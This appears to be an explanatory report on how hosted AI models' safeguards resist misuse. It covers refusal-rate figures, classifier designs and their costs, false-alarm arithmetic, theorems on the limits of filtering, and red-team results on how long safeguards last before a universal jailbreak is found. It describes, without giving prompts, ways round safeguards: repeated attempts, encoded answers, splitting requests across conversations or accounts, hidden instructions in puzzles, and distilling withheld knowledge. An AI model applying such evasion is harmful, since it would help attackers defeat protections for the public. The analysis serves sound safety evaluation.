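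Andy Arditi and colleagues studied the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. In each model, refusal depended largely on a single feature, which they identified as one direction in the lists of numbers the model computes as it reads. This feature affected whether the model refused but had little effect on its ability to answer. Strengthening such a feature makes a model refuse more often without reducing its knowledge.

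Training has changed since then, partly in response. Qi and colleagues showed that developers can make a model better at refusing partway through an answer by training it on examples in which it starts to go wrong and then corrects itself. Safe-completions should also help, because the grader reads the whole answer and can penalise a dangerous detail anywhere in it. OpenAI's current models also reason at length before they answer, which the company says lets them apply its written policies to the request and makes them harder to talk into breaking those policies.

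It is unclear how far the 2024 findings still hold for the leading hosted models. Arditi's measurement requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for these models. The newer methods make refusals more robust, but they still score only what the model writes.

### The 2026 refusal figures

OpenAI ran the following tests on the models without the classifiers normally used with them. The prompts came from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use, and OpenAI had kept them out of training.

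| Biology prompts | What the score counts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe responses | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe responses | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless | Responses without a needless refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

The share of unsafe responses to severe prompts fell from 5.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2 percent for its successor, Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had been slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 Thinking on both kinds of risky prompt, but far less likely to refuse harmless ones, which looks like a trade of safety for usefulness. Astra lost only a little of that usefulness, as needless refusals rose from 1.1 to 2.2 percent.

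Judging from OpenAI's description, most people who send severe prompts in these tests don't try very hard to disguise them, so the company also tests against prompts built to defeat refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on computer security, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, roughly one request in twelve still got through the model's own refusals.

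The system card describes two further kinds of jailbreak test. In the static test, attacking models wrote fixed sets of prompts on biology, violence and computer security. Half of each set came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Otherwise, a high score might only mean that Astra had learned to recognise prompts from the attackers used in its training. Astra refused at high rates, which OpenAI attributes to robustness training.

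The comparison with older models makes Astra look somewhat better than it is. The attackers wrote their prompts to work against earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. A new set written to work against Astra would probably lower its score too.

In the multi-turn test, the attacker reads each response and adjusts its strategy. OpenAI also held these attackers out of training, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. Scoring is stricter too, because the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's n attempts. Astra outperformed earlier models on this test, which is better evidence of general robustness than the static result because the attacker could adapt to Astra's responses.

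Astra did less well on an outside test, SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, which contains biology requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, along with harmless ones. With its classifiers on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests in the first group and answered 95.3 percent of the harmless ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the older model refused 66 percent and answered 99 percent, and the best models refuse more than 90 percent of the high-risk prompts.

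OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol by itself is 99.8 percent safe, while SecureBio found that the model refused only 83 percent of hazardous requests with extra protection. The two organizations judge responses by different standards, and SecureBio counts refusals whereas OpenAI counts safe responses. Some of the answers that SecureBio marks as failures may contain little of use to an attacker, and SecureBio has cautioned that the answers the model gave instead of refusing varied considerably in risk. Still, a reader who knew only OpenAI's figure would think the system much safer than would a reader who knew only SecureBio's.

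Even OpenAI's own figures shift between reports. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.943 on severe biology prompts. Its October score was 0.954, according to a Chinese-language news summary, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, which also reports 0.980 for GPT-6 Sol, the version of GPT-6 for paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI warns that test sets, graders and model versions change over time. The difference of 0.011 between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores is unremarkable for most purposes, but it is more than five times Astra's failure rate of 0.002, so the third decimal place deserves little weight.

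### Losing refusals between versions

Developers have to train each new model to refuse, and this can fail. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. With the biology classifiers off, the first variant refused only 2.1 percent of requests on the DNA-screening benchmark. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request. The new model sometimes replaced the dangerous part of the task with something harmless and then helped. This lowers the immediate risk, but SecureBio thought the help could still carry over to dangerous cases.

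SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and by November 6 it had an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had already blocked every request, so ordinary users would probably never have noticed the gap. SecureBio still wants the model's own refusals to work, because vetted customers may use a model with some classifiers off and jailbreaks can defeat classifiers.

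The problem apparently extended beyond that benchmark. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks weaken. He describes the regression as partly mitigated.

These events came two months after OpenAI released its most robust model to date, so a long hold time for one version is weak evidence about the next. They also show the value of outside testing before release, since OpenAI supplied the corrected variant only after SecureBio's report.

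### Why 99.8 percent is a weak guarantee

An average refusal rate describes what happens when many people each send one request. Somebody who wants a particular answer badly enough will send many. Suppose that each attempt gets a safe response with probability 0.998, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. As with leaked copies of a film, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

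1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 0.63.

So a model with an excellent average would probably fail against someone who spent an afternoon or two on it. The attacker would have a 50 percent chance of succeeding after about 350 attempts, and a 95 percent chance after about 1,500.

By the same calculation, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of success after 17 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.943. Against Astra, reaching the same chance takes 500 attempts. That is real progress, and it may well deter people who are merely curious. But it adds hours for a determined attacker, and much less for one who can automate the requests.

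However, real attempts are not independent, and the 0.998 is an average over different prompts. Models that fail in different ways can have the same average. Suppose two models each give safe responses to 998 of 1,000 test prompts. The first has a 0.2 percent chance of failing each time it receives any prompt, so anyone who repeats one prompt 500 times will probably get a harmful answer. The second always fails on two particular prompts and never on the other 998, so repetition doesn't help, but anyone who finds one of the two can reuse it and share it with others.

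A test like OpenAI's multi-turn one can help tell the two models apart, because it measures how the pass rate falls as the number of attempts grows. The first model's pass rate would fall to about 37 percent after 500 attempts, while the second's would stay at 99.8 percent however many times the attacker repeated each prompt.

OpenAI's prompt-injection results show that a formula treating attempts as independent can badly misestimate an attacker's chance of success over repeated tries. In the company's own tests, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 percent for Astra. At those rates, the formula gives an attacker with 15 tries about a 44 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and a 3 percent chance against Astra. The testing company Gray Swan estimated the chances at 27.0 and 8.5 percent, so the formula was too high for Sol and too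 low for Astra. The two companies' tests used different attacks, so the exact size of these differences means little.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts. If the first attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of success and each failure raises that chance by a hundredth of its current value, to 0.202 percent on the second attempt, the attacker reaches even odds of success after about 150 attempts, instead of 350 without learning. This rate of learning is invented, and a skilled attacker might learn much faster. Skilled attackers also look for the subject or phrasing on which the model is weakest, but an average success rate gives that weak point no extra weight.

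Refusals offer more protection when an attack requires several answers. OpenAI says it worries less about any single answer in biology, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with several steps. If an attack required ten separate answers, and each attempt at an answer had a 0.2 percent chance of success, the attacker would need 5,000 attempts on average. A universal jailbreak would remove this advantage, because the same method would work for every answer.

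Thousands of failed attempts are also easy to notice on a hosted model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Under this boundary, the model also refuses many dual-use requests it would normally answer, and Astra scored 0.977 for safe responses in biology. An attacker may therefore face a more cautious model after repeated attempts, or lose the account. However, OpenAI's threat model includes people who divide their work among several accounts, and their failed attempts may be counted separately for each one.

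## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Refusal training is rarely the only safeguard on a leading hosted model. A prompt that gets past the model's refusals usually has to get past classifiers too.

### One request, several checks

A user who asks GPT-6 Astra why an experiment on a respiratory virus keeps failing may be a student or may be trying to make a weapon. OpenAI classifies this kind of troubleshooting as higher-risk dual-use help, and its monitoring system restricts such help more tightly than the model's own refusals do.

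The system starts with a fast classifier that checks only the topic. If the conversation has nothing to do with biology, chemistry or computer security, the screening ends there. The virus question concerns biology, so it goes on to a slower check that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to decide which category in a list of threats, if any, an answer belongs to. The system blocks answers in high-risk categories.

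For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. OpenAI added the classifiers that do this in July 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If they predict harmful content, the system stops showing text to the user while a separate check reviews the content. The system then either blocks the answer or lets the text continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each one.

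A blocked user may still get an answer from a weaker model. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI let people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. With its Fable models, Anthropic usually switches the user to a weaker model automatically and tells them, but it blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Switching is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous capability. In that case, a mistaken block inconveniences the user much less than a flat refusal would.

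The last check comes later and applies to the account. Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or ban the account. A business that serves many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

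Classifiers may also screen more than the conversation. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic screens everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

### How a classifier learns what to block

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described the company's approach, which begins with a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. They used the rules to generate large amounts of artificial training data, added a large pool of harmless text, and trained the classifiers on both. To change what counts as harmful, the developer rewrites the rules, generates new data and retrains the classifiers.

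The 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier did not see the request, so it could miss answers that looked harmless by themselves but were harmful as replies to a particular question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the request. Testers found serious breaks about half as often per attempt, but the new system used 50 percent more computing because a larger model had to read every answer.

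To cut the cost, the researchers put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap one reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. It can afford many false alarms, since it only sends the exchange for a second look. If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and a fraction f of exchanges goes on to the second stage, then

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂.

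In the first version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10 percent of traffic on to it. Average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times what running the second classifier on everything would take. The first classifier accounted for most of this, so any further large saving had to come from reducing its compute.

The researchers then replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a very simple formula applied to activations that the model has already computed:

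score = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. For one mid-sized open-weight model, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5 percent of traffic reaching the second stage, the average computation falls to about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

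A probe must detect harm while the model is still writing its answer, but the probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and a single odd token could trigger a false alarm. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time and gave most weight to the passages the probe rated most likely to be harmful. When an exchange reaches the second stage, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55 percent) and the classifier's (45 percent). This worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

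| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system used the least compute and had the fewest serious breaks per attempt. Its refusal rate was 0.05 percent in a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38 percent for the original 2025 system. But their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent, so the new architecture can't explain most of the drop. All of these classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Computer security is probably harder to screen, because harmful and harmless requests look more alike.

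### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier scores each exchange, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra zone the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, dangerous requests score above 80, and someone finds a wording that lowers any score by 10 points. If the threshold is 80, that wording lets through requests that would otherwise score between 80 and 90, which are dangerous. If the threshold is 50, it lets through only those that would otherwise score between 50 and 60, which are probably harmless. The margin wouldn't help against a wording that lowered every score by 50 points, which is roughly what a universal jailbreak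 does.

With a wide margin, the first break may therefore not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic says that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026, including the one that led to the model's temporary shutdown, got only into the margin and reached nothing dangerous. Measuring durability by the number of days to the first reported break would still count them as failures of the safeguard.

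The margin also blocks customers' legitimate requests. Fable 5 had the widest margin Anthropic had used and blocked almost all biology questions at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company wanted to release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. In computer security, CSO reported that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, saw routine defensive work such as incident response go to the weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's launch figure that fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered a switch. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 percent above, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers also covered computer security.

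Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. In August it rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. In computer security, the margin first widened because the classifier Anthropic trained after the June break flagged more routine coding. Kelly reports that in September the company told users of its coding tool to expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session with Fable 5.1.

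Fewer false alarms can mean that the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or that the developer has moved the threshold and accepted more risk. Anthropic describes the biology change as the first kind, and says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content. Outsiders can't easily verify this. Customer complaints can therefore lead a developer to weaken an access restriction that nobody has broken.

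### Ten thousand false alarms

Very few requests are harmful, so even an accurate classifier will be wrong about most of what it blocks. Suppose that a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000.

In the example, only about one blocked request in a hundred is harmful. Catching every harmful request would add just one correct block. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000, compared with about one in 1,000 in the example.

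Two-stage systems help because harmful requests make up a larger share of those that reach the second classifier. If the first stage forwards 5.5 percent of these requests, including nearly all the harmful ones, the harmful share rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 5,500. The slower and more accurate check then runs on 550,000 requests instead of 10 million.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the provider responds to a flag. Sending 10,000 harmless questions to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance, but banning 10,000 people to stop 99 would be hard to defend, so there is good reason to look for repeated flags before acting against an account. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month gets one false alarm on average. If false alarms occurred at random, that person would have about a 0.4 percent chance of getting five or more in a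 month.

False positives cluster among people who work on sensitive subjects. A virologist or security engineer will trigger the classifier repeatedly and look much more suspicious than someone who asks one dangerous question among hundreds of ordinary ones. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a "coarse tool" for this reason, and directs legitimate users to its vetted-access programmes.

### Layers that miss the same things

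Developers layer safeguards such as refusals and classifiers, an approach they call defence in depth. If refusals miss 5 percent of harmful requests, classifiers miss 5 percent, and the misses are independent, only 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05) get past both. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show that real checks can be far from independent. The company tested its monitoring system on difficult examples, including borderline cases from real use, and measured the share of risky ones it flagged. The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming that all the figures cover the same examples.

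| | Check on prompts | Check on answers | Whole system | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Computer security | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

In biology, the whole system missed about four times as many examples as it would have if the two checks' misses were independent. In computer security, the check on prompts caught almost nothing that the check on answers had missed. One likely explanation is that both checks are based on the same list of threats and so tend to miss the same cases. These examples were hard by design, so the system presumably catches a larger share of ordinary harmful requests, but attackers look for the hard cases.

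### What the theorems rule out

Some computer scientists have tried to prove that filtering can't work in general. Their proofs are sound, but deployed systems only partly meet the assumptions.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. A filter that judges code by what it does therefore can't always be right. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. Still, antivirus companies have found the practical version of the problem very hard.

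Their next result concerns filters that screen answers by meaning. If a model can rewrite its answer in any code the user asks for, and the user can reverse the code, then any permitted text could stand for any forbidden text. A filter that has access only to the answer, and not the code, must therefore block everything or allow everything.

This was a reasonable worry about filters that read only answers. An exchange classifier also reads the request, and Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover filters that use both, or filters that read the model's internal activity. The proof also requires a model that can perfectly follow any instruction to disguise its answers, while real models get worse at a task when they have to do this. Cunningham and colleagues measured this decline with two attacks on the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level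 science fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one attack and 32 percent under the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers may be able to find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

The paper's third argument is harder to counter. A user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Each answer is acceptable on its own, so a filter that judged single answers perfectly would allow them all. The argument holds only if the filter can't connect the conversations and the user knows which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. Someone who knows that much needs less help, so this method is more useful to experts than to novices.

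Deployed systems mostly meet the first of these assumptions, because their real-time checks look at one conversation at a time. OpenAI lets its monitors look across conversations for accounts it considers high-risk, but a user with several unconnected accounts may still avoid that. Kaunismaa and colleagues also found in 2026 that training another model on permitted answers can teach it what the safeguards were meant to withhold.

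Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a weak filter can guard a strong model. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker chooses two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after squaring r t times and dividing by n. Anyone who knows p and q can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent shrinks from 1,024 to 4, and the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Everyone else has to do ten squarings, one after another. With much larger numbers the puzzle can take as long to solve as its maker likes, and cryptographers believe that using more computers at once doesn't help.

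Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, someone can hide a harmful instruction in a request by putting it in a puzzle of this kind. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't, so it can't tell the request from a harmless one.

Deployed classifiers do run much faster than the models they guard, since developers want them to use little compute. But the proof relies on a model built to look for puzzles and follow the instructions it finds in them, which ordinary models don't do. The proof also covers only filters that screen requests without access to the model's internals. Probes and activation classifiers have that access, so they may detect a harmful instruction once the model has worked it out. Like the 2001 theorem on obfuscation, this one shows only that no method works in every case. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived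 weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks.

A separate theorem in the same paper covers filters that read both the request and the answer, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It assumes that neither the model nor the filter can directly detect whether an answer is harmful, so the harm shows only when somebody acts on it. This assumption fits a business plan with a hidden bad effect better than instructions for making a known toxin, which an expert would recognise. The theorem probably matters less for the misuse that current classifiers target than the piecemeal requests that Glukhov and colleagues describe.

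### Why finding software flaws has no clean boundary

The theorems assume there is a correct answer about which content is harmful. In dual-use work there often isn't one, at least not in the text. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Even someone who understood the request perfectly wouldn't know what the requester planned to do with the result.

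Anthropic sorts computer security requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign use includes debugging and installing security updates. Whether a penetration test is legitimate or a crime depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner agreed. The classifier can't confirm either from the conversation, so Fable 5 currently blocks all high-risk dual use requests.

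Finding flaws is the hardest case because defenders and attackers start with the same task. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and ordinary debugging sometimes uncovers one by accident. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 only from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and from automatically writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw.

That policy is sensible but hard to enforce. To apply it exactly, a classifier would have to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find, perhaps before the model has found it, even though the classifier is a smaller, less skilled model. It would also need up-to-date information on what every rival model can do. Those capabilities change every few months, so a flaw that is forbidden in June may be permitted by December.

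Blocking exploits also hinders defenders, who often write a harmless demonstration to learn whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first. OpenAI measured how often its safeguards let such work through. With the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that required a demonstration exploit. With the looser safeguards that OpenAI gives defenders after checking who they are, it completed 92 percent. For simulated attacks of the kind that security teams run against their own systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent.

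## How long hosted safeguards hold under expert attack

Refusal rates and blocking rates describe how a safeguard handles a large batch of test prompts. Red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack a safeguard to measure or improve it, more closely measures how long the safeguard holds. The testers continue until they find a universal jailbreak and record how long it took.

The table collects the main published results for hosted models. Most of the figures in hours come from UK AISI, several of them from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The figures in dollars come from FAR.AI's automated tests, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

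| Model | Date | Domain | Tester | Access | Effort to first universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | 2024–25 | Biology | AISI | Not stated | About 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | 2024–25 | Biology | AISI | Not stated | Over 7 hours |
| One unnamed model, two domains | By late 2025 | Biology; less guarded topics | AISI | Not stated | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes |
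| Claude with Constitutional Classifiers | 2025 | Chemical weapons | Members of the public | Public demonstration | One full success in about 3,700 hours combined |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Computer security | AISI | OpenAI supplied the test requests | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Mid-2026 | Computer security | AISI | Extensive inside information | Often within hours, in every round |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Weapons and computer security | FAR.AI | Preset attacks through the API | $58 |
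| Gemini 3.1 Pro | July 2026 | Same | FAR.AI | Same | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Same | FAR.AI | Same | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mid-2026 | Computer security, among others | Four private companies | Feedback on which safeguard blocked them | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

Few of these rows are directly comparable. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model it tested, and AISI's two-domain result comes from a single model. Most other rows differ from one another in tester, domain and access.

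### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier model. For the later model, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new method. AISI credits the extra layers of safeguards, including classifiers, that several companies had added by then, and their greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

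Much of this 40-fold increase probably came from blocking publicly available methods. That is worth doing, but a developer gets that gain only once. Making it take 40 times longer for an expert to find a new method is a different and probably harder problem.

Each model was tested only once, so luck could have played a part. If the two safeguards were equally strong and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work, the second would still last at least 42 times as long as the first in about one pair of tests in 43 (1 ÷ (1 + 42)). That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but AISI presents the pair as an example of progress, not as a random sample, and the two models may come from different companies.

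The time experts need to find a jailbreak can vary almost as much between subjects as between models. On one model, AISI's experts took about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biology and about 10 minutes for less guarded topics. Some safeguards cover only one category of request, and AISI suggests that categories with fewer legitimate uses are easier to defend. A tester who switched from biology to another subject could easily miss six months of progress in safeguards.

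More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters much more.

### The 2026 tests

AISI's more recent figures are for computer security, where finding a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks.

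AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6 before its July release. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for computer security in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, without seeming to make the model less skilled. AISI expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

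The long tasks matter because OpenAI's threat model assumes a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. As in biology, that length protects only against an attacker who needs a new jailbreak each time.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 percent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's performance, whereas attacks on the older Constitutional Classifiers considerably lowered Claude Opus 4's science score. With blocking on, the jailbreak at first succeeded on 10.0 percent of tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

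The safeguards mostly stopped the method that took decades of chip time to produce, but AISI's experts needed only hours to find methods that got through. The two efforts may have faced different versions of the safeguards, which would make the comparison unfair. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a large amount of compute as a substitute for skilled people.

OpenAI reports a better result for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Four private companies attacked its safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block. OpenAI then used ExploitBench, a computer security test of exploit writing, to check how much of the model's skill survived.

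OpenAI's own searches still found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and the company says it has since added protections against them. Its criteria for jailbreaks also seem to have changed since GPT-5.6, when it first screened them by whether they produced forbidden output on several examples, so it is hard to say how much of Astra's better result comes from a stronger model.

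There seems to be no public figure yet for how many hours experts need to get past the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of both Astra models on a simulated company network, with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results show what someone who got past the safeguards could do, but they don't measure how hard that would be.

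Testers of the original Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing before launch. Shortly after launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### A price for each model

FAR.AI's leaderboard avoids some of these problems by running the same attacks on every model. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, most adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. Experts then assembled 500 more from the same components.

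FAR.AI first tested each candidate on eight harmful requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half, it went on to 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, to the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a candidate universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (three quarters) in any one of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and computer security.

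| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |

On the weaker models, experts needed far fewer tries than random search. Finding a universal jailbreak by drawing random candidates would take about 16 tries on average for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while one or two tries would usually be enough with the experts' candidates. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains, the success rates of random and expert-built candidates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems good at finding where a model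 is weak, but it greatly underestimates how weak the model is there.

The dollar figures are much less certain than they look because they depend on how the cost is calculated. For computer security on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24, which is roughly what FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate that an attacker would spend $206 to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, after correcting for near-duplicates. That rises to $954 if the attacker runs the full test on every candidate instead of screening them first, about 40 times the lowest estimate. The models rank in the same order under all three calculations, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices.

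The estimates exclude the work of building the toolkit. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so an attacker might pay $58 for instructions that don't work.

In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, which fits AISI's finding that developers defend this subject best. However, FAR.AI's automated grader missed about 24 percent of the answers that human reviewers judged harmful, and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even a perfect biology jailbreak would score only about 67 percent, below the 75 percent bar. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because expert-built candidates cleared the bar in biology ten times on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, because of the misses, the biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are weaker evidence of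 safety than they would be with an accurate grader.

Grader error is less of a concern for the two strongest developers. FAR.AI's reviewers read 100 answers each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second look, judged none harmful, so the grader probably missed few successful attacks on those models.

FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. If all four models could explain how to make a particular weapon, the restriction lasts only as long as the weakest of their safeguards. This argument applies less to a skill that only the strongest models have, because switching to Grok 4.5 wouldn't give the attacker Fable 5's ability to find software flaws.

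### Why AISI broke GPT-5.6 and FAR.AI didn't

In the summer of 2026, AISI repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours, while all 1,500 of FAR.AI's candidate attacks failed against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family. AISI had also broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, while FAR.AI found no working attack on that model. The difference in results therefore probably comes from the methods rather than a quirk of one model.

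FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance and deliberately left out methods that adapt to the target, because it wanted to set a minimum standard that any serious developer should meet. The attack components came mostly from public sources, which developers can also study. A model that passes has good defences against combinations of known techniques, but it may still be vulnerable to a person who watches how it responds and thinks of something new.

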